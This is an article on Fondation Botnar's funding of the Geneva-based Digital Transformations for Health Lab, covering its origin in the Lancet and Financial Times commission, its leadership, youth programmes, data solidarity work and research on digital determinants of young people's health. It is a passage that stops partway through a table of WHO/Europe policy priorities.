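# Fondation Botnar and the Digital Transformations for Health Lab (DTH-Lab)

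## From the commission to a funded lab, 2019 to 2023

The Digital Transformations for Health Lab (DTH-Lab) is a policy and research consortium based in Geneva. It works on the rules and institutions that determine whether digital technology helps or harms people's health, focusing mainly on young people. The lab started in August 2023 with a grant from the Swiss foundation Fondation Botnar, to build on what an expert panel, The Lancet and Financial Times Commission on Governing Health Futures 2030, had recommended two years earlier. Most of the lab's leaders and much of its vocabulary came from the commission.

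Fondation Botnar is a philanthropic foundation in Basel that funds work for the health and wellbeing of young people around the world. USI's *Fondation Botnar*, a Swiss university's guide for grant applicants, says the foundation focuses on young people who live in cities, and presses for young people to have a say and for fair use of artificial intelligence (AI) and digital technology. Fondation Botnar's *DTH-Lab*, its own account of the lab, most clearly explains why it funds work on governance. The foundation expects digital tools to improve health services, disease prevention and the way people look after themselves, but holds that without good governance these tools can also damage health and deepen inequality.

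### The commission, 2019 to 2021

According to DTH-Lab's *Frequently asked questions*, a Lancet Commission usually brings experts together for two or three years and ends with a report and recommendations. This one began in October 2019 and published its report on 24 October 2021. Its co-chairs were Ilona Kickbusch, a professor at the Graduate Institute in Geneva, and Anurag Agrawal, then at a genomics institute in Delhi. The other 17 commissioners included academics, people from aid organisations, and officials of the World Health Organization (WHO), the OECD and the European Commission.

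*The Lancet and Financial Times Commission on governing health futures 2030* (Kickbusch, Piselli and colleagues, 2021) describes the panel's task as exploring how digital health, AI and other emerging technologies converge with universal health coverage, the goal that everyone can get the health services they need without financial hardship. United Nations member states adopted this goal as a Sustainable Development Goal target for 2030, and when the commission reported, at least half of the world's population still lacked full coverage of essential services. *Digital Health and AI*, on Kickbusch's website, says more specifically that the commission was to advise on digital development that serves children and young people, on the policies most likely to improve health and equity where resources are scarce, and on governance under real geopolitical and economic conditions.

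The commissioners used "digital transformations" to mean the many processes through which digital technologies and platforms become part of all areas of life, including health. The term is broader than digital health, which usually means apps, telemedicine and electronic records. It also covers technology companies' business models, the spread of false information and government surveillance, since these can affect health even when no clinic is involved. The commissioners gave special attention to people aged 25 and under, who are generally the most exposed to digital technology. They also thought that young people's health would be a good test of whether a society's digital policy was right.

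The evidence for all this was patchy, and the commissioners admitted it. Researchers still disagreed about how digital technology affects population health, and most of what they knew about the wider effects of data extraction came from the social sciences rather than medicine. Kickbusch and colleagues still argued that governments should act at once, on the precautionary reasoning, long familiar in public health, that waiting for proof is itself a risk when the possible harm is large. The recommendations therefore rest more on a judgement about risk than on measured effects, and the job of gathering much of the missing evidence fell to whoever took over the work.

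The commission produced some of its own evidence. It reviewed the latest available digital health strategies of ten African countries with very young populations, including Nigeria, Ethiopia and Tanzania. None of the ten gave specific consideration to children and young people in developing digital technologies or managing health data, and none mentioned involving them in writing or monitoring the strategy. The commissioners pointed out that a strategy document shows what a government intends, not what it has done. They also used machine learning to sort the G7 countries' aid projects by their written descriptions. Of about $95 billion in bilateral aid a year between 2016 and 2018, some 1.4%, or $1.31 billion, went to projects that used digital technology in any way, and $424 million of that was for health. The commissioners thought these figures were probably too low, because the method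 depends on what donors chose to write down.

The report closes with four action areas. The first asks decision makers, health professionals and researchers to treat digital technologies as determinants of health, in the way that they already treat income or housing. Next comes public trust in digital health, which the commissioners considered arguably the most urgent of the four because progress there would make the rest easier. The third area is data solidarity, an approach to health data that protects individual rights while directing the value of the data to the public good. The last is investment in what a digital health system needs in order to work at all, such as national strategies, financing and trained staff. Most of the main demands carry a date:

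| Action area | Earlier deadline | By 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Digital technologies as determinants of health | 2023: governments revise research and innovation policy to shape digital health markets and resist the concentration of power in big technology companies | Universal, affordable and safe connectivity; an end to digital and health divides |
| Public trust | 2025: national strategies to protect health and digital rights | A governance role for regions and cities; large programmes in civic and digital health literacy |
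| Data solidarity | 2023: an international classification of health data, with shared rules and technical standards | Data trusts, cooperatives or similar institutions in all countries |
| Investment in digital health systems | 2025: stronger national strategies with costed investment plans | Permanent training programmes for health workers |

Two of these deadlines fell in the year the lab opened. In its August 2023 FAQ, DTH-Lab attributed the lack of progress to digital divides, power imbalances, persistent inequality, and weak and uncoordinated governance. It did not assess which deadlines governments had met.

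Fondation Botnar was already involved at this stage. The co-chairs and the secretariat declared grants from the foundation, the Children's Investment Fund Foundation, the Wellcome Trust, the Swiss Agency for Development and Cooperation, and GIZ, the German development agency. The foundation was also a partner in the commission's online policy and youth dialogues. Its later grant continued this relationship, but the foundation was now the main funder rather than one of five.

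### From four recommendations to three

A year after the report, the two co-chairs and the commissioners Rohinton Medhora and Njide Ndili announced in Governing Health Futures 2030's *One year on* that the commission was coming to an end and that they were preparing a lab to succeed it. They also summarised the four recommendations as three: governments should recognise the digital ecosystem as a determinant of health, they should govern it by public values and with precaution, and young people should help to design digital health systems.

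Cutting the four action areas to three recommendations also changed their content. The 2021 report treated young people as a concern throughout but gave them no action area of their own. They now had their own recommendation, which was listed first by the time of the launch. Data solidarity had moved under governance. Investment in health systems, including costed plans and training programmes, was no longer on the list, perhaps because a policy consortium has no health system to finance. DTH-Lab's brochure for the public launch, *Governing digital transformations for health*, contains both lists, a few pages apart.

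The lab announced itself on 10 August 2023 in a news release, DTH-Lab's *Lancet and Financial Times Commission transitions into a Digital Transformations of Health* (2023). Its three areas of work matched the shorter list:

- digital-first health systems, in which digital services are the normal first point of contact, with young people at their centre;
- value-based governance, the lab's term for steering technology by stated public values such as equity and human rights;
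- the digital determinants of health, meaning the features, uses and governance of digital technologies that influence health.

Fondation Botnar's current project page lists a fourth area of work, digital citizenship for health, which is about people's ability to engage critically with the digital systems that affect them. DTH-Lab's earlier announcement on the commission's website, *Introducing the Digital Transformations for Health Lab*, included this topic in the work on digital-first systems.

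The founders chose the word "lab" because they expected to experiment and adapt, and because a lab could form partnerships with private companies, which a Lancet Commission could not. The FAQ sets out six steps. The lab would work with young people to identify problems, gather evidence and fill gaps in it, bring people together to design solutions, test those solutions with governments, develop proofs of concept that others could copy or expand, and persuade policymakers and companies to adopt them. Several of these steps end in a paper or a meeting, but testing and proof of concept require a government willing to try something and a way of telling whether it worked. The lab named India and Nigeria as the main places for such pilots.

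Stefan Germann, the foundation's chief executive, described a somewhat different use for the lab in the August release. He expected it to produce policy evidence for advocacy coalitions such as Transform Health, which campaigns for digital health care as a route to universal coverage. A lab can produce this kind of evidence as well as evidence from trials, though the two differ.

### Structure and leadership

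The University of Geneva's Faculty of Medicine hosts the lab, which has its offices at Campus Biotech in Geneva. The commission's secretariat was also in Geneva, at the Graduate Institute, according to the commission's website, Governing Health Futures 2030. Antoine Geissbuhler, the dean of medicine, said the lab could draw on the expertise of the university's Geneva Digital Health Hub, Institute of Global Health and Geneva Science-Policy Interface.

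Two further hubs were to lead research and programmes in low- and middle-income countries. The Indian hub is at Ashoka University's Koita Centre for Digital Health. PharmAccess, a non-profit that works on the financing and quality of health care in sub-Saharan Africa, runs the hub in Nigeria. The Koita Centre's *Research Projects pre-2025* calls the arrangement a "distributive governance model", with the three hubs as core partners. The "pre-2025" in the title may only reflect when the work began, or it may mean that the Indian part of the lab has ended.

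Kickbusch became director of the lab, and Aferdita Bytyqi executive director. Bytyqi, an architect and urban planner by training, had already run the commission's secretariat, as Governing Health Futures 2030's *Aferdita Bytyqi* sets out. Above the staff sits a steering committee, which at the start had seven seats:

- Kickbusch and Agrawal, the commission's former co-chairs
- Medhora and Ndili, former commissioners
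- Bytyqi
- one young person, in a seat that rotates
- one representative of the host institution

The committee has one youth seat and none for Fondation Botnar. Its power is less certain. According to the FAQ, it makes the strategic and governance decisions, but Bytyqi wrote in the October brochure that it gives advice on them.

Four of the seven members had sat on the commission and a fifth had managed it. The two partner hubs have similar ties, since Agrawal is a dean at Ashoka University and Ndili is the country director of PharmAccess in Nigeria. These people knew the recommendations and had the contacts to pursue them, but the arrangement also put the people who had written the programme in charge of carrying it out and deciding which parts came first. Outside scrutiny would have to come from the host university, the funder or independent researchers.

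### The public start in October 2023

DTH-Lab was formally inaugurated at the World Health Summit in Berlin in October 2023, before just over 50 people from universities, companies, international organisations and youth networks. The lab's *Building Foundations for Better Health in the Digital Era* (2023) records the speeches. Kickbusch asked for attention to shift from digital health to digital transformations for health, with goals that come from health values. Barbara Prainsack of the University of Vienna presented PLUTO, an online tool for assessing the public value of a given use of data. Jessamy Bagenal, an editor at *The Lancet*, spoke about a planned series on the digital determinants of health that the lab would coordinate. The series appeared in October 2026.

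Alexander Schulze, Fondation Botnar's chief programme officer, welcomed the way the lab spread its governance across several continents. He also wanted it to find ways to hear from young people in remote areas and places with poor digital access.

Two of the guests raised the more awkward question of whether digital health interventions work. Marelize Gorgens of the World Bank, a peer reviewer of the commission's report, said that governments often ask the bank for evidence that such interventions are effective. David Novillo Ortiz of WHO's European office said that many digital solutions go into use before anyone has measured their outcomes. Both remarks were about the field as a whole, but they apply equally to a new organisation that proposes its own solutions.

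The founders introduced the lab to readers of *The Lancet* in the same month. The comment *Making digital transformations work for health* (Agrawal, Kickbusch and colleagues, 2023) appeared online on 11 October 2023 and in print the following July. Agrawal and Kickbusch wrote it with Medhora, Ndili and Louise Holly, a former member of the commission's secretariat. All five gave the lab as one of their affiliations. They declared that a grant from Fondation Botnar supports the lab and that they had no other competing interests. Because the comment is by the lab's founders and appeared in the journal that had co-sponsored the commission, it should not count as an outside assessment.

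### The grant and its end date

Fondation Botnar's grant runs for three and a half years. Its size is not public. Neither the foundation's project page nor the launch release on the University of Geneva's website gives the amount. The foundation does publish such figures for other grants. On 29 August 2023, less than three weeks after the lab's launch, it announced a further 50 million Swiss francs for a child health research centre of the University of Basel and ETH Zurich (*An investment in more research to benefit children and adolescents*, 2023). Without a figure for the lab, outsiders cannot compare its output with its cost.

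DTH-Lab says that, besides the grant, it receives money or in-kind help from Ashoka University, PharmAccess and the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung. It does not give amounts for these contributions either.

The three-and-a-half-year grant most likely expires at the end of December 2026, because the lab dates its first phase from July 2023 to December 2026, a period of exactly that length. Counted from the August launch, the grant would end in February 2027. The term "first phase" suggests that the founders hoped for a second. As of early December 2026, there is no public word of a renewal, a new main funder or a change of legal form.

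The lab kept working through its last funded year. In April 2026, De Silva - Mitchell (2026) passed on a call for eight research fellows to work from May until the end of October (*Take part in DTH-Lab's Being Online*), and the lab still gave Campus Biotech as its address. Its website advertises the webinar for the new Lancet Series, hosted jointly by the lab and the journal (DTH-Lab, *Unsafe by design?*). An undated OECD profile, *Aferdita Bytyqi*, lists Bytyqi as executive director. The firmest statements that Kickbusch is director still date from 2023, and nothing public points to a successor.

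## Young people and health data: the lab's work from 2023

The lab promised that young people would be partners in all its work, not only beneficiaries. In practice they take part as Regional Youth Champions, research fellows, members of an open network or workshop participants. These roles differ a good deal in how much work they involve and how much say they give young people.

### Champions, fellows and the network

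Regional Youth Champions each represent a region of the world for a year. The commission had appointed a first cohort, and the lab continued the scheme. Almost 600 people applied for the year beginning in October 2023, according to DTH-Lab's *New Regional Youth Champion Cohort Announced*. The lab interviewed 35 and chose 11, all aged between 18 and 30 and with experience of youth networks. Three represented Europe and Northern America, while one represented Central and Southern Asia, which includes India.

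Champions report the concerns of young people in their region, help to design research and press outside bodies to include young people. Opportunity Desk (2024) reported that the lab offered the 2024–25 cohort $200 a month for roughly seven hours' work. Applicants had to live in the region they wanted to represent, speak and write good English, and have a bank account. These practical conditions rule out some of the young people in remote and poorly connected places whom Schulze had asked the lab to reach. Much of the work is outreach. In *CoE thematic dialogue on social media and children's mental health*, for example, Goeschl and Kuhrn describe speaking as champions to the Council of Europe, the continent's main human rights organisation.

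The fellowship is for students and early-career professionals from low- and middle-income countries. Each fellow supports one area of the lab's research. Nine fellows from Africa and Asia took part in 2024 and presented their findings in a two-part online series, according to Global Health Connector's *DTH-Lab Research Fellows Dissemination Series*. The lab recruited again for 2025 and 2026.

Anyone interested can join the #MyHealthFutures network by filling in a form that takes less than two minutes. The network had more than 1,200 members by April 2025. That number shows how many people the lab can contact, but because joining is so easy, it is weak evidence of how many contribute.

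Apart from the one youth seat on the steering committee, the roles open to young people are consultative. Whether they are credited as authors varies by publication. Three champions did background research for the lab's 2026 guide to health systems and designed and ran consultation workshops, but they are listed in the acknowledgements, not as authors. Salman Khan, who is also acknowledged in the guide as a champion or fellow, seems to be the lead author of an article on chronic disease in India and similar countries (Khan and Jhaveri, *Combating noncommunicable diseases in a digital world*, 2025) and a co-author of *Empowering sustainable futures* (Eldeeb, Khan and colleagues, 2025), on digital citizenship and climate change.

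### From "digital-first" to "digitally enabled"

The workshops began in September 2022, before the lab existed, when the commission's campaign team asked 18 young people from 12 countries to imagine a digital-first health system in 2045, according to Governing Health Futures 2030. Such foresight exercises are meant to let participants start from what they value rather than from the limits of current services. The lab later held regional consultations with more than 600 people under 30 from 80 countries. Participants settled on six values for a digital health system, which should be equitable, trustworthy, humanistic, ethical, inclusive and accountable. Their priority health needs were mental health, sexual and reproductive health, nutrition and fitness, climate-related illness, and noncommunicable diseases such as diabetes.

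The lab used these results in its guide for health ministries, *Digitally enabled health systems that address the needs of young people* (Mitra and Silberzahn, 2026), published in June 2026. By then the lab had changed its main term to "digitally enabled", meaning that digital services complement in-person care instead of being the usual way to enter the health system. The change fits what young people had told the lab, since they wanted the two combined.

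Mitra and Silberzahn reviewed 87 national digital health strategies and found that 57% mentioned neither young people's needs nor any initiative for them. Most of the others dealt with children only under headings such as maternal health or vaccination. Sweden was an exception, as its strategy has included online health information for young people since 2010. Swedish regions and municipalities also fund UMO.se, an ad-free website for people aged 13 to 25.

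The guide sets out eight "levers", four on what a system should contain and four on how to build it. Some of the advice is quite specific:

- Give adolescents their own access to their electronic health record and phase out their parents' access, as Finland and Estonia do.
- Put young people on ethics boards and data governance councils.
- Offer services by text message, by automated phone line and in person, as well as by app.
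- Fund digital services in schools from a dedicated budget line.

The evidence that such systems improve health is weaker. Mitra and Silberzahn cite a count in which 163 of 204 publications found a benefit from digital health, but the count comes from a volume that Silberzahn co-edited. It also does not measure the size of the benefits, and journals are more likely to publish positive results. The guide appeared about six months before the lab's first phase was due to end, which leaves little time to find out whether any government will use it.

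### The WHO declaration and the youth statement

Fondation Botnar credits the lab with helping to draft and launch the WHO Youth Declaration for Healthy and Inclusive Societies in 2024. The foundation does not say which parts of the text came from the lab or its young members, so the lab's influence on the declaration is hard to judge.

The youth statement on digital citizenship for health came out of a five-day meeting in Budapest in February 2025, which the lab held with the International Youth Health Organization and the Council of Europe. Gray (2025), in *Digital citizenship for health*, describes how the organisers chose the participants. Applicants had to be under 30 and live in a Council of Europe member state. Two trainers graded each of the 82 applications, and the team kept the share of women among those selected at 65%, the same as among the applicants. It filled 25 places, and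 24 people came. The organisers had wanted a mix of disciplines, but most participants had a background in health.

On the last two days one group drafted the statement while another designed an online platform. Five participants then took on the job of finishing the text. The draft named five concerns and attached recommendations to them:

- accessibility and inclusion
- literacy and education
- digital wellbeing and online communities
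- trust
- reliable health data and data privacy

Gray also reports that during the week participants asked to be partners in making health policy and digital spaces, and for teaching that combines digital, health and civic skills. They wanted more chances to meet in person, because growing up in a digital world is lonely, and they insisted that AI should never replace human connection. Davit Kvrividze, one of the trainers, argued in *From Users to Decision-Makers* that young people are often shut out of decisions about the platforms that affect them. The lab published the finished statement later in 2025. Fondation Botnar lists it among the lab's main publications, along with the annual review for 2024, *Shaping Digital Health Futures*.

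In one exercise in Budapest, three groups each received a different picture of 2045 and estimated how likely it was. The group whose picture showed little or no progress put the chance at 85%, the group with the hopeful future at 65%, and the group with the grim one at 60%. Each group rated only its own picture, so the three figures cannot be combined into a forecast. Of the 20 participants who filled in the evaluation form, 19 called the experience positive or very positive. They filled it in on the final day, too early to know whether the meeting had changed anything beyond the event itself.

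The platform was the other product of the week. The partners failed to win a Council of Europe grant to continue the work, but the lab still planned to build a prototype at Ashoka University in September 2025 and to introduce the platform in 2026. *Digital citizenship for health: Mapping and evaluation of existing platforms* (Ogundipe, 2026), a study for the lab, supported the idea. It assessed 38 websites and other resources that teach young people digital, health or civic skills. All of them provided information, but only 17 helped users to practise a skill, and 29 covered just one of the three subjects. Seven met at least nine of the study's 13 criteria.

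Ogundipe alone scored each criterion yes or no, and two experts from the lab reviewed the scores. The criteria came from the lab's own consultations and objectives. The study is useful as an inventory, but it cannot show that young people would use a new platform if the lab built one.

### What data solidarity means

Privacy and control over data were high priorities for the young people in the regional consultations. The lab responds with data solidarity, an approach it adopted from the commission. The fullest account of this approach is *Data Solidarity* (Prainsack, El-Sayed and colleagues, 2022), a white paper published before the lab opened. It starts from the observation that many people will accept some risk or burden to help others in whom they recognise something of themselves. If people take such risks with their data, the paper argues, society owes it to them to support data uses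 that benefit the public, help those who come to harm, and claim a share of the profits that companies make.

Most data protection law relies on informed consent, under which an organisation explains what it wants to do with a person's data and the person agrees or refuses. Prainsack and colleagues think this puts too much of a burden on individuals. People receive so many requests that they stop reading them. Some services turn away anyone who refuses, and some companies design their screens to steer users towards agreeing. Consent also doesn't protect people who were never asked. If an analysis finds that people who buy sports goods online are more likely to default on a mortgage, a lender can use that pattern against customers whose data wasn't included in the analysis.

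The white paper also rejects the idea that data is a kind of private property. If everyone controlled only their own data, each person would still face a large company alone, and collective action might become harder. Prainsack and colleagues want individuals to keep meaningful control, with public oversight as well.

They would also regulate data by its use and not by its type. Existing law gives extra protection to sensitive categories such as health records. Yet harmless-looking data can do damage too: environmental measurements that show high levels of toxins in a district could lead insurers to treat its residents worse. The white paper therefore sorts uses by the public value they are likely to create and the risk they pose:

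| Public value | Risk | Example in the white paper | What should happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Acceptable | A hospital reuses de-identified urine samples for research on disease | Public support, through lighter regulation where necessary or public money |
| Low | Low | A clothing company tailors its advertising to customers' tastes | The use can go ahead, but some of any corporate profit returns to the public |
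| High | High | A transport company plans its trains with detailed location data, which it could also use to raise peak fares | No go-ahead unless a redesign brings the risk down to an acceptable level |
| Low | High | A social media company looks for ways to make people who post hateful content more active | A ban, with fines that deter even powerful companies |

A use has significant public value if it will plausibly bring clear benefits to many people, to society as a whole or to future generations. Benefits for disadvantaged groups weigh more. The definition also requires that nobody is likely to suffer significant and undue harm. This blurs the scheme's categories, because a high-risk use would be hard to count as high-value. The white paper also contains a smaller mistake. It says that a risky but valuable project moves into the low-value class once a redesign has made it safe, but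 by its own definitions the project should move into the class that deserves public support.

In this invented example of how the scheme works, a city gives its secondary school pupils an app for recording their sleep and mood.

- The health department uses de-identified totals for each district to decide where to send school counsellors. Many pupils benefit and the risk is small, so the city should make this easy and perhaps pay for it.
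- The company behind the app studies which colour schemes pupils prefer, in order to sell more copies elsewhere. This does little for the public and little harm. The company may go ahead, but it should return part of the profit.
- Researchers want to link named records to location data to predict which pupils will harm themselves. They might save lives, but a leak or a false alarm could do serious damage. They have to wait until they have redesigned the project, for instance by dropping the location data and leaving the names with a clinic.
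- An advertiser wants to reach pupils on days when their mood is low. The law should forbid this.

All four uses draw on the same app. Under a consent model, a pupil might have agreed to them all with a single tap, but that agreement would not be enough to permit the advertising under data solidarity.

### From glossary to practical guide

The Vienna researchers have worked with the lab since May 2024 (University of Vienna, *Data Solidarity Project*). Their first joint product was the Data Solidarity Glossary, by Prainsack and Kickbusch, which appeared in September 2024. It defines the key terms of the approach and compares data solidarity with concepts that readers might confuse with it (University of Vienna, *Publication*, 2024). Prainsack, Kickbusch and Seliem El-Sayed presented the glossary at the European Health Forum Gastein in Austria, where El-Sayed also demonstrated the PLUTO assessment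 tool (University of Vienna, *Data Solidarity Glossary Launched at European Health Forum Gastein 2024*).

*Putting data solidarity into practice*, a 51-page guide for authorities, companies and other organisations, followed in 2025 (DTH-Lab and University of Vienna, 2025). According to the University of Vienna team's slides, available on the website of Poland's data protection authority, PLUTO assesses benefits, risks, inclusion and redistribution. It then places a data use in one of three zones: "facilitate", "mitigate or share", or "prohibit". The middle zone appears to merge the two middle rows of the table above.

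It is less clear what advice governments have received. Fondation Botnar says the lab has brought young people and policymakers together with bodies including Africa CDC (the African Union's public health agency), the OECD and Poland's presidency of the EU Council. The foundation does not say that the lab advised Africa CDC on data rules, or that any rules changed as a result. The lab's most direct advice to governments on health data is in the 2026 guide, which recommends that people be able to see who has opened their health record, decide who may open it, and complain to an independent body.

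### Objections and replies

It matters who judges public value, because a company can describe almost any product as good for society, and a government can do the same for surveillance. Prainsack and colleagues accept that their scheme needs rules on who makes the assessment and by what criteria. They suggest asking large businesses for more detailed evidence than small firms and public institutions, which have fewer staff to produce it. PLUTO makes the reasoning easier to inspect, but it does not settle who should make the final decision. *Ethical and social implications of public–private partnerships*, which is sympathetic to data solidarity, adds that somebody has to define how much risk is acceptable and that self-regulation by companies is futile.

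*Towards trust-based governance of health data research* attributes researchers' difficulties with European data protection law to an unresolved choice between solidarity and privacy, and proposes basing governance on trust instead. Prainsack and colleagues reply that privacy is partly a collective good and that solidarity does not allow collective needs to overrule individual ones. They concede that the two sometimes clash, and want safeguards against sacrificing a person's rights to an alleged public interest.

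A more fundamental objection comes from *A solidarity paradox*, a paper on the data registers of welfare states. People support a public health service because they know roughly whom it helps. According to the paper, the later uses of health data are undefined and part of a global economy, so people cannot tell who will benefit or with whom they are showing solidarity. Assessing each new use separately would partly answer this objection, but only if someone keeps track of the data after it leaves the register.

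The scheme also assumes that useful data is available. *Consumer health technology data in the German healthcare system* applies the scheme to data from consumer health devices and apps. Interviewees said this data was plentiful, but access was patchy and there was no common infrastructure. Public support for a valuable use achieves little if a company will not release the data.

Compensation is the least developed part. Someone who pays more for insurance because of a pattern in other people's data may never find out, and would struggle to prove it in court. Prainsack and Buyx wrote about a harm mitigation fund in *Thinking ethical and regulatory frameworks in medicine from the perspective of solidarity* (2016). *Solidarity or Segregation?* (2026), which applies data solidarity to OpenAI's ChatGPT Health, recommends harm mitigation bodies as an accessible remedy. The Vienna team's slides,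 made after the 2025 guide, still present such a body as a proposal.

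## Digital determinants of health and AI: research and policy advice from 2023

The lab's work on the digital determinants of health is broader than its work on data solidarity, because an app can disturb people's sleep or lower their mood even if its maker handles their data well. The lab took the idea of digital determinants from the commission, and since 2023 its staff have defined it more precisely, argued for it in journals and written advice on it for European governments.

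### How a digital determinant works

In public health, a determinant is a condition, such as income or housing, that makes good or bad health more likely across a population. *Informing Policy Responses to Digital Technology Use and Youth Mental Health* (Holly, Vishwanath and colleagues, 2026) defines the digital determinants of health as the characteristics, features, uses and governance of digital technologies that influence health-related behaviour, health outcomes and the delivery of care.

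Push notifications show how these parts fit together. A social media company earns its money from advertising, so it needs its users' attention. Its designers make the app send an alert whenever a friend replies, and they leave alerts on by default. A 14-year-old who keeps the phone by the bed sees an alert at 11 p.m., answers because friends expect a quick reply, and stays to scroll. If this happens most nights, the teenager sleeps less and feels more stressed. Governance can address this at the design stage, where a government could require companies to switch off night-time alerts for children.

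Some evidence supports the separate links. Holly, Vishwanath and colleagues found studies that associate alerts with distraction and anxiety, and long hours on devices with poor sleep. But few studies examine individual features. Many still measure screen time, which counts an hour of chatting with a close friend the same as an hour of scrolling. Depression and loneliness may also lead young people to use their phones more.

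### The case for a public health response

The lab made its case mainly in opinion articles. In *Public health interventions to address digital determinants of children's health and wellbeing*, a Viewpoint in *The Lancet Public Health*, Holly, Demaio and Kickbusch (2024) argue that children's use of digital technology and the time they spend in digital environments are important determinants of their health. They argue for public health interventions but do not report a trial of any.

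Holly, Naing and colleagues (2025) argue in *Health promotion and the digital determinants of health* that the digital revolution and the growing role of AI are widening people's view of what shapes health, as the Industrial Revolution did when it led them to look beyond individual causes of illness to social, economic and environmental conditions. They want the health promotion community, which tries to improve the conditions that shape health, to lead the response because it has experience of working across government and challenging industries that damage health. The paper treats AI as one of the forces behind the change but does not propose a set of rules to govern it.

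This article is an editorial co-written by Samantha Thomas, the editor-in-chief of the journal that published it. As quoted in Health Promotion International, it also warns of the political influence of the big technology companies and calls for action on political and digital determinants together.

The comparison with other harmful industries is limited, because health agencies want people to stop smoking altogether. Social media can do harm, but it can also give isolated young people company and support, as the lab acknowledges in its own evidence review. A policy that simply reduces use would take away some of that company and support.

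### Broader definitions

*A scoping review and expert consensus on digital determinants of health* (van Kessel, Seghers and colleagues, 2024) defines these determinants differently, as any factors tied to the digital world that can directly or indirectly influence health or well-being. The researchers reviewed 204 publications and listed 127 health determinants that had emerged or changed as society went digital. They classed 37 as digital, 33 as social, 33 as commercial and economic, and 24 as political. The list includes internet access and digital literacy, but also firewall protection, food security and physical activity.

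The researchers and other contributors then rated how urgently policymakers should consider each determinant, on a scale from 1 to 5. To count as highly urgent, a determinant needed a median rating of at least 4, with at least 80% of raters giving it a 4 or 5 and little spread between ratings. Those rated moderately urgent went to a second round. In the end, 30 of the 127 determinants qualified as highly urgent. Digital divides and a person's health or disability status ranked highest, according to Health Populi (2024), a health policy blog. The ratings reflect what experts who had also helped compile the list wanted governments to address, and are not estimates of how much each determinant affects health.

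The co-authors include Kickbusch, Holly, Agrawal and Ndili, so the lab's leading figures have put their names to both this broad definition and the narrower one.

A sharper disagreement appears in Shaw, Atuire and colleagues (2026), in *A global call to action on the digital determinants of health*. They sort existing definitions into four groups, according to whether the definition concerns technology inside health care, technology as a separate influence on health, its effect on other determinants such as employment, or digital change in society as a whole. Underneath is a dispute about causes. Some researchers treat technology as a cause of good or bad health in its own right. Others think it mainly strengthens or weakens causes that were there before, above all inequality. Shaw and colleagues hold the latter view and consider the commission's report its most compelling statement. They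 describe effects at three levels:

- **Primary effects** reach individuals and communities directly. Someone searching for health advice may find accurate information or a false rumour.
- **Secondary effects** pass through a country's institutions. Electronic records can help clinics to coordinate care, while a biased algorithm can make a public service worse.
- **Tertiary effects** pass through the global economy and politics. Technology companies lobby governments, spread insecure platform work and collect data in poorer countries without giving anything back.

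The notification example belongs mostly to the primary level, as does much of the lab's work on young people's mental health. The lab's definition includes governance, but it treats the features of a technology as influences on health in themselves. The lab seems to have moved somewhat away from the commission's idea here, towards one that is narrower and easier to test.

Davis (2025), also a co-author of the paper by Shaw and colleagues, criticises the tools guiding countries' digital health strategies in *Political determinants of digital health* because they do not prompt governments to consider law, governance and civic engagement. Davis argues that the response to HIV shows that governments and civil society can examine such factors systematically. The lab makes a similar demand in its 2025 editorial, so the two sides differ on this point more in emphasis than in principle.

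### What the definitions mean for measurement

The choice of definition affects what a researcher must measure. Suppose a health ministry wants to know whether notifications harm teenagers' sleep. Under the lab's definition, the obvious study is an experiment that turns notifications off for a random half of the participants and compares how the two halves sleep. Using the list of 127 determinants, the ministry would more likely survey how many teenagers have a problematic relationship with their devices. Researchers who follow Shaw and colleagues would ask whether notifications harm teenagers more if they are already worse off, which requires good data on their living conditions.

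All three studies could be sound and still produce different results. For example, the survey might show that problematic use is rising while the experiment shows only a small effect on sleep.

Some entries in the long list also overlap, so a ministry that turned them into a score would count some things twice. Cyberbullying is both a separate determinant and an example of problematic internet use. The explainability of AI, meaning whether a person can reconstruct how a system reached its prediction, appears as a feature of technology and as part of a policy determinant.

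The three-level account is even harder to test. Shaw and colleagues argue that digital change also affects people who do not use the technology, through the economy and politics. If they are right, comparing users with non-users would miss part of the effect, because it reaches both groups.

They also call technology a "mediator". In statistics, a mediator is a step in a causal chain. For example, social media may lower a teenager's mood by prompting comparisons with people who seem better off. A moderator changes the strength of an effect, as gender seems to do for the effect of content about appearance. Something that amplifies or reduces the effects of poverty is a moderator. Researchers test for the two in different ways, so anyone who wanted to use the framework would first have to settle which one it describes.

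### The 2025 brief on youth mental health

The lab's main attempt to turn the concept into policy is WHO/Europe's *Addressing the digital determinants of youth mental health and well-being*, published in May 2025. Fondation Botnar describes it as joint work by the lab, WHO's European office and Poland's health ministry. The lab's staff prepared the brief and the research behind it, with Ananya Choyal, Louise Holly and Padmini Vishwanath as the primary authors. WHO/Europe started and guided the project and published the brief. Two experts from the Polish ministry's Mental Health Council helped refine the text while Poland held the presidency of the EU Council.

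The work started from a large school survey, which found that the share of adolescents with problematic social media use rose from 7% in 2018 to 11% in 2022, and that 12% were at risk of problematic gaming. The team then reviewed research on technology and mental health, mapped policies in 42 countries and at EU level, and consulted outside experts. WHO/Europe's *Addressing the digital determinants of young people’s mental health and well-being* (2025), a 55-page annex, contains the detailed results.

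The 2026 scoping review by Holly, Vishwanath and colleagues is the journal version of this project's evidence review, which Holly and Vishwanath carried out between December 2024 and February 2025. Although it appeared 17 months after the brief, it is not new or independent support for the brief.

Holly and Vishwanath found 7,420 records and included 226 publications: 63 reviews and 163 individual studies. Of the individual studies, 107 looked at a single point in time and so could not establish whether technology use came before poor mental health. The results were mixed, though links with negative outcomes were more frequent, and the most vulnerable young people seemed to suffer most.

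Because of the short timetable, the team did not fully assess the quality of the studies. It also did not check how many of the individual studies appeared in the included reviews, so it may have counted some findings twice. For both reasons, this is not a formal umbrella review, which would combine existing reviews under stricter rules. Holly, Vishwanath and colleagues acknowledge these limits but still conclude that certain platform features are inherently harmful and pose risks to every user. The research is too mixed, and includes too few studies of individual features, to support such a strong claim.

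The policy mapping showed that many governments had left families to handle the problem through parental controls and recommended ages. Newer policies in France, Ireland and the United Kingdom put more pressure on companies. Health ministries and young people had played only a small part in making these policies, and few governments had evaluated whether the policies worked.

WHO/Europe addresses its eight priorities to health ministries and public health agencies, although many of the measures need action by others:

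| Priority | Examples of what it involves | Who would act |
|---|---|---|
| Make young people's digital well-being a policy priority | A senior official in charge, an advisory group, a regularly updated action plan | Health ministries and public health agencies, with young people |
| Apply proven public health strategies | Awareness campaigns, health warnings on phones and platforms, smartphone-free schools | Public health agencies, with schools and other sectors |
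| Develop clear guidance | Recommendations on healthy technology use for each age group | Countries together, with support from WHO and young people |
| Hold industry to account | Data sharing with researchers, taxes on profits, safety features on by default | Governments, which would impose duties on technology companies |
| Support new laws and regulation | Proposals for stronger rules, monitoring of existing ones | Health ministries, backed by health professionals |
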